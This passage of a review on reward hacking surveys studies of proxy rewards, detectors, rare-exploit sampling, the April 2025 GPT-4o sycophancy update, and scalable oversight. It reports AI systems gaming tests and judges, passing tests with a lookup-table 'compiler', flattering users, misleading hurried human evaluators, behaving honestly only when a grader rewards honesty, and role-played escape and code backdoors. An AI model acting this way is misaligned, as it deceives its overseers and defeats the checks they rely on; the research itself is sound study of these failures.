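With the frozen proxy, the policy ended up writing useless completions of about 17 tokens, at a KL divergence of only 1.35. The anchored run kept 86% of the fully checked run's final gold reward while testing about a tenth as many programs. The judge's labels were off by 0.32 on average, which explains why retraining on them helped less.

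The experiment used one random seed and a weak reward model, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. Gold reward also fell well below its peak in the fully checked run, where there was no proxy to exploit. Some of the decline in the other runs may therefore have had another cause, such as unstable training.

The checks repaired the proxy but did not work as an alarm. Before the experiment, Reddy and Karmakar predicted that the proxy's average absolute error on the checked programs would rise and fall with the gap. The rank correlation was 0.06, below the 0.5 they had required. Absolute error counts underrated programs as well as overrated ones, which may partly explain the low correlation. The experiment also had only 15 retraining rounds, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The result suggests scheduling checks regularly instead of waiting for the average absolute error to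 rise.

### A proxy whose gap stayed flat

The gap doesn't always widen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on competition maths. The reward was a 26-billion-parameter model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, and they had calibrated that model on 1,024 labelled answers by other models. They also compared all 25,600 training samples with the answer key but didn't use the results for training.

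The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. Accuracy on a held-out maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards.

A developer could have seen this with far fewer than 25,600 labels. The reward's error on a single answer had a standard deviation of about 0.27, so about 230 labels would give an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap from −0.05 to 0, if the earlier gap is known. When a proxy is accurate, its errors vary less, so detecting its failure takes fewer labels, at least at first.

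Training only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed gave an average reward of 0.28 and a true accuracy of 0.17. The proxy therefore overestimated accuracy on these problems, although the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout. This shows that the gap between reward and accuracy on one mix of prompts can be a misleading guide to the gap on another. The main run was also short and used a single seed, so it provides little evidence about much heavier optimization.

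### Changing the format to test the score

Evaluator stress tests, which Akter and colleagues developed, aim to reduce how much human checking is needed. They rewrite an output in one set of versions that change its format but keep its content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and in another set that change the content but keep the format. If $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ are the average drops in the judge's score, the test statistic is

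$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

A value above 0.6 suggests that the output owes its score mainly to its format. (The statistic is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but it comes to 1.6 in the paper's own example of format exploitation, because rewriting the content raised the score.)

The full detector combines this test with a check of the policy's reasoning and a tracker of the correlation between judge and human ratings. On 1,200 outputs labelled by people, 74.2% of its alarms were real (precision), and it caught 78.6% of the exploits (recall). A comparison elsewhere in the paper gives slightly lower figures, 71.7% and 75.2%. The detector typically gave its first alarm three checkpoints before people began to prefer the original policy's outputs.

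Exploits made up about 17% of those outputs. If they made up 1%, precision would drop to about 11% at the reported false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

The stress test alone caught only 11–18% of exploits that don't depend on format, such as confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations. The correlation tracker caught 67–71% of them, but it needs human ratings of current outputs, so detecting most of these exploits depended on gold labels.

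The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for simulated games and robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for a combination of six detectors, some of which compare the proxy with the true reward. These figures are therefore not evidence that stress tests work without gold labels.

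### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report a more promising signal that uses no gold labels. They trained policies to answer medical and science questions, and a language model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. A panel of three stronger models supplied the reference judgements.

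With a weak checker, training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the checker had newly credited at the first checkpoint, and 65% by the end of training.

Their signal, the self-internalization gap, compares the policy with itself. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then compute how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

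$$\Delta = \text{average per token of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it saw it. Answers written with the rubric work as a reference because they were already good before training and stayed good throughout.

In all four main runs, which used a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The researchers repeated the medical runs with the weak checker on larger policies. For 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's scores (steps 250 and 200, respectively). For 32 billion, it peaked at step 325, 75 steps before the panel's scores.

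Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. The signal was accurate, but even stopping at the reward peak would have lost little in these runs, and each configuration had only one seed.

The panel is also not a gold standard. In the medical run with a strong checker, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78% of questions, because the trained policy's answers were longer and contained more errors. The self-internalization gap kept improving until the end of that run. The gap can show when a policy stops getting better at satisfying the rubric, but not that the rubric leaves something out.

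### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

If an exploit appears once in a million outputs, a developer needs about three million random samples for a 95% chance of finding it. Importance sampling needs fewer if the developer already knows what the exploit looks like. The developer changes how outputs begin so that the exploit appears more often, then gives each exploit found a smaller weight to compensate. If the altered process writes a certain opening once in 100 tries and the policy writes it once in a million, each exploit that follows that opening counts as 1/10,000 of an exploit.

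Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat a method that extrapolates from a small model's internal activity. The open-model research group EleutherAI then tried importance sampling on reward exploits. Its researchers wrote 1,200 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole in their tests, and gradually trained a 20-billion-parameter model on some of the exploits.

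To make exploits more common, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to give exploiting solutions without showing reasoning. The copy still reasoned when allowed to. They started the original model's reasoning with the first words of the copy's reasoning, then let the original model finish. The table compares the estimated exploit rates with rates measured from about 20,000 ordinary samples.

| Training step | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
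|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

The early estimates of the exploit rate were two to five orders of magnitude too low, with the first about 100,000 times too low. A later estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a rate. The researchers traced the early error to using openings about cheating, which missed the most common route to an exploit. At step 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that didn't mention cheating.

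The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Their slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it did not. But most of those ten came from models trained on other data, and EleutherAI considers the task too easy to prove much. The experiment also used supervised training on known exploits rather than reinforcement learning, which might discover new ones.

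In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for an altered model by sampling only from the original. They repeatedly shift the sampling budget to unfinished outputs whose internal activity suggests they may lead to the rare event. This method might catch the accidental exploits that EleutherAI's openings missed, although the experiments concern safety failures, not policies in training.

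### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Spot checks also fail if developers test for the wrong thing or overrule the results. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks had shown.

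The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning tends to optimize whichever objective is easiest to improve.

Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally but had not asked these testers to look for it, and none of its deployment evaluations measured it. The company released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

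By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. User approval was part of the new reward, so asking more users whether they liked the answers would have measured the proxy more precisely without measuring the gap between the proxy and the intended goal. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A useful spot check would have tested something other than approval, such as whether the model corrected users who were wrong, with prompts chosen for that purpose.

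OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, and planned an optional early testing phase for some users.

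## Do more capable policies outrun what humans can validate?

In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, escalating from padded answers to manipulated judges and rewritten tests. This view combines three claims: more capable policies find more exploits, find them sooner, and write outputs that people cannot judge. The evidence for the first two claims is mixed, and in some recent experiments the stronger models exploited the proxy less. There is less evidence on the third claim, but it matters more for the correction loop, because fresh labels help only if the labelers are right.

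### Sudden drops as policies grow

In an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward proxies for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and glucose control and for the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the policies' size, training time, control over their actions and quality of observations. More capable policies earned lower true reward under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, the drop was sudden because policies above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour.

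One traffic simulation used average speed as the proxy, as in the earlier example of cars blocking a motorway's on-ramps. Small policies merged their car, which slowed the others slightly. Only the larger policies stopped their car on the ramp.

These jumps occurred between policies of different sizes, so a proxy validated on a small policy may not hold for a larger one. Checking that the proxy and true reward were correlated would not have been enough either, because in most of the environments they were positively correlated even when the policy exploited the proxy.

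Pan and colleagues also tested whether distance from a trusted policy could serve as a warning sign. For each task, they compared the actions of 10 to 23 policies with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. Each of their three distance measures had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task but above 0.85 on another.

Greater capability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger policies steered better, survived longer and scored more points.

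Experiments with language models have not shown a steady trend with policy size. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for two policy sizes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric training runs, the panel's scores peaked earliest for the middle of three sizes. However, experiments with only two or three sizes could easily miss a threshold.

### The judge's accuracy and the capability gap

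How quickly a policy learns to fool a judge could depend on the capability gap between them or on the judge's accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations. Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths and rewarded them using a frozen judge's estimate of whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key. The study used eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 policy-judge pairings.

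The judges made errors even before training began. For each pairing, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, but it also accepted 16–56% of the starting policy's wrong answers. Training then made accepted wrong answers more common. The table shows seven of the pairings. AUROC measures how well the judge's scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, and "half fooled" means that the judge accepts half the share of wrong answers it initially rejected.

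| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUROC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Steps until half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 19 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 26 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 192 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 90 |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 44 |
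| 0.5B | OLMo 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 25 |

(The 192 is an estimate from a statistical model, since three of the four runs ended before the judge was half fooled.)

The small policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge in 26 steps, while the larger policy took 90 steps to fool the 7-billion-parameter one. The small policy was further behind its judge, so if the gap between policy and judge determined how long this took, it should have needed at least as long as the larger policy. A second comparison of this kind gave the same result.

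The final depth of exploitation was also more closely related to the judge's accuracy than to the gap. Its rank correlation was −0.69 with the judge's initial AUROC and −0.30 with the gap, and only the first correlation's interval excluded zero. But Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings that share judges and policies are too few to rule out the gap explanation. The judge's size was a poor substitute for its accuracy, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting very different shares of the small policy's wrong answers.

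The successful exploits were mostly ordinary mistakes. After 57 steps, the larger policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this answer at 0.82 out of 1.

Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that had fooled the judges. The first mistake was a wrong plan in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. These answers were not longer than other wrong answers, apart from a negligible difference in one pairing. An out-of-distribution score would probably have had little to detect.

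None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four percentage points. Training on the answer key with the same settings raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges probably limited that policy's gains. The smaller policy gained too little from the answer key to support the same conclusion.

The experiment covers one task, and the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy. The results are therefore weak evidence about people supervising a system much better than they are at the task. Wang also cites research in which more accurate maths verifiers remained exploitable, especially after fine-tuning.

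### Better at the task and better at exploiting

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Held-out tests combined the features as a user would, for example in a database query that joins two tables, groups the results and filters them. The agents revised their programs repeatedly against the visible tests, so the optimization happened while they worked, not in training.

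Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, but no model's gap was zero. Extra rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

The gap grew with the size of the task, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Developers tend to give stronger models bigger tasks, so the benefit of a stronger model could disappear in practice.

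Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it also includes genuine mistakes, such as two features that work separately but don't share data properly. Stronger models also write better software, which explains part of their result.

Scale also helped, but only up to a point, in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One of the rewards checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A 235-billion-parameter model supplied the gold judgements.

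| Model size | Responses judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% |
| 4B | 33.2% |
| 8B | 19.1% |
| 32B | 18.3% |

Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of the responses were worse than the same model's responses before reinforcement learning. A reward that also compared responses with reference answers reduced that share to 26.4% and the hacking rate to 11.9%. It improved average quality at every model size, while the refusal-favouring reward still lowered it at the largest.

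The benefit of scale also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test that rewarded only one exact refusal phrase, the hacking rate with one algorithm fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With the other two algorithms, the rate stayed at roughly 50% and 67%.

These results fit together if "more capable" means both better at the task and better at exploiting. Suppose a model solves a share $s$ of its tasks honestly, and finds an exploit with probability $x$ when it can't. Exploits then make up $(1-s)x$ of its outputs:

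| | Solves honestly, $s$ | Finds an exploit otherwise, $x$ | Exploits among outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, ordinary tasks | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Strong model, ordinary tasks | 80% | 60% | 12% |
| Strong model, very hard tasks | 10% | 60% | 54% |

The strong model is three times as good at finding exploits, but it produces slightly fewer of them on ordinary tasks because it can usually complete those tasks without one. A developer who tested it only on ordinary tasks would be misled about how it behaves on harder ones.

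The calculation assumes that an honest solution scores as well as an exploit. This holds for the visible software tests, which a correct program passes, but not for the traffic simulation, where keeping the car on the ramp produces a higher average speed than any way of merging. When the exploit scores higher, greater capability leads the policy away from the true goal. The reward that favoured refusal also scored an exploit above an honest solution.

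### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers harder for people to detect. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

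| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests as the reward | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed, so these evaluators would have reported an improvement from a spot check when none had happened. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Some wrong programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote, and the code was harder to read. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

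Wen and colleagues also tried a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these errors.

Humans could have caught the errors. The correct answers about the stories came from people with no time limit, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the programs were correct. The study therefore shows that training can get errors past hurried checking, which produces most preference labels, but not that it can get them past careful checking.

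In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not see the stories. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, training could only improve persuasion.

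When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. That makes the original result look fragile. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately left out information to imitate reviewers who lack time to check long documents.

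Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They therefore did not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training, but this probably happened because neither the policy nor the reward model could do the task. Developers would create the same conditions by training a policy on questions that are too hard for it and that labelers have no time to check.

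### Overseers weaker than the system they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to estimate how fast oversight fails as the capability gap widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the players with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games out of 11.

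They estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Across a total gap of 400 points in general ability, it succeeds:

- 51.7% of the time in debate, where the overseer judges an argument between two opponents
- 13.5% in the party game Mafia, where the overseers look for a hidden killer
- 10.0% in finding backdoors in code
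- 9.4% in a role-played attempt by an AI to escape

In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. This agrees with Wang's finding that the judge's ability matters more than the gap in ability between the judge and the model being judged. Stronger models won more often when planting backdoors, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and those that worked were no harder to spot.

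Dividing a gap in ability into stages doesn't always help, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and neither side has an advantage at equal ability. One stage spanning 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two stages of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability, the success rate is 50% with one stage, 58% with two and 52% with four. The earlier case for moving a policy in small, checked shifts depends on the labels staying accurate at every stage, which is doubtful here.

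The overseers in these games were all language models, so the percentages don't apply directly to people. The debate result also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other and don't cooperate to mislead the judge.

### Checkable and uncheckable domains

On some tasks, models may already be more reliable than the experts who would check them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and the organisers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. After the final runs, the organisers found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the grading key allows for the different choices the models made.

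When a policy is very accurate, its disagreement with a gold label can be weak evidence that the policy is wrong. If a policy is right 98% of the time and the experts' gold labels are right 94% of the time, about three quarters of the disagreements are the experts' mistakes. A developer who retrained a reward model on the disputed labels without rechecking them would make the model worse.

A program could check the final answers to these problems. Chandra and colleagues point out that much of physics has no such answers, because researchers first have to build theories, ask good questions and turn them into calculations. A high score on the calculations is weak evidence that a policy can do this earlier work.

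For mathematical proofs, a machine can check the whole argument, not just the answer. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, in October 2026 with a proof that the program Lean had checked. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another central problem in the field, also has a Lean version, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

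Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so nobody has to understand the argument to know it is valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and that the proof adds no assumptions, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof by hand.

For such a checker, the error $e$ in the coverage bound is zero on every possible proof. The bound $C\,e$ therefore stays zero however far the policy moves, so the policy cannot leave the validated region. A policy could still exploit a badly worded theorem, but becoming more persuasive would not help it.

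Software tests fall in between, because they give exact results but cover only part of what users want. One agent in the study by Zhao and colleagues passed the visible tests with a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Summaries and advice usually have no exact checker, so human judgement remains the standard, and the results on persuasion apply most directly to them.

### Policies that respond to the grader

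Spot checks also assume that a policy behaves the same way whether or not anyone is grading it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards.

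To measure this, they fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer completing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
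|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training. Their preferences changed little in comparisons that did not involve the grader. The effect was larger still in another model, gpt-oss-120b, after the researchers trained it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

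The researchers planted these beliefs artificially, the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released, and the size of the effect varied between tasks. But the late checkpoint's 9% shows how a policy could look honest during a check because it expects the grader to reward honesty.

The usual remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong goal is to add training cases where the proxy and the true goal disagree. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work on a reward-seeking policy. If the policy correctly predicts what the grader will reward in the new cases, it behaves as intended there and earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. New labels have the same limitation, because they cover only outputs that somebody grades. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December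 2026) describes an evaluation in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96% of cases.
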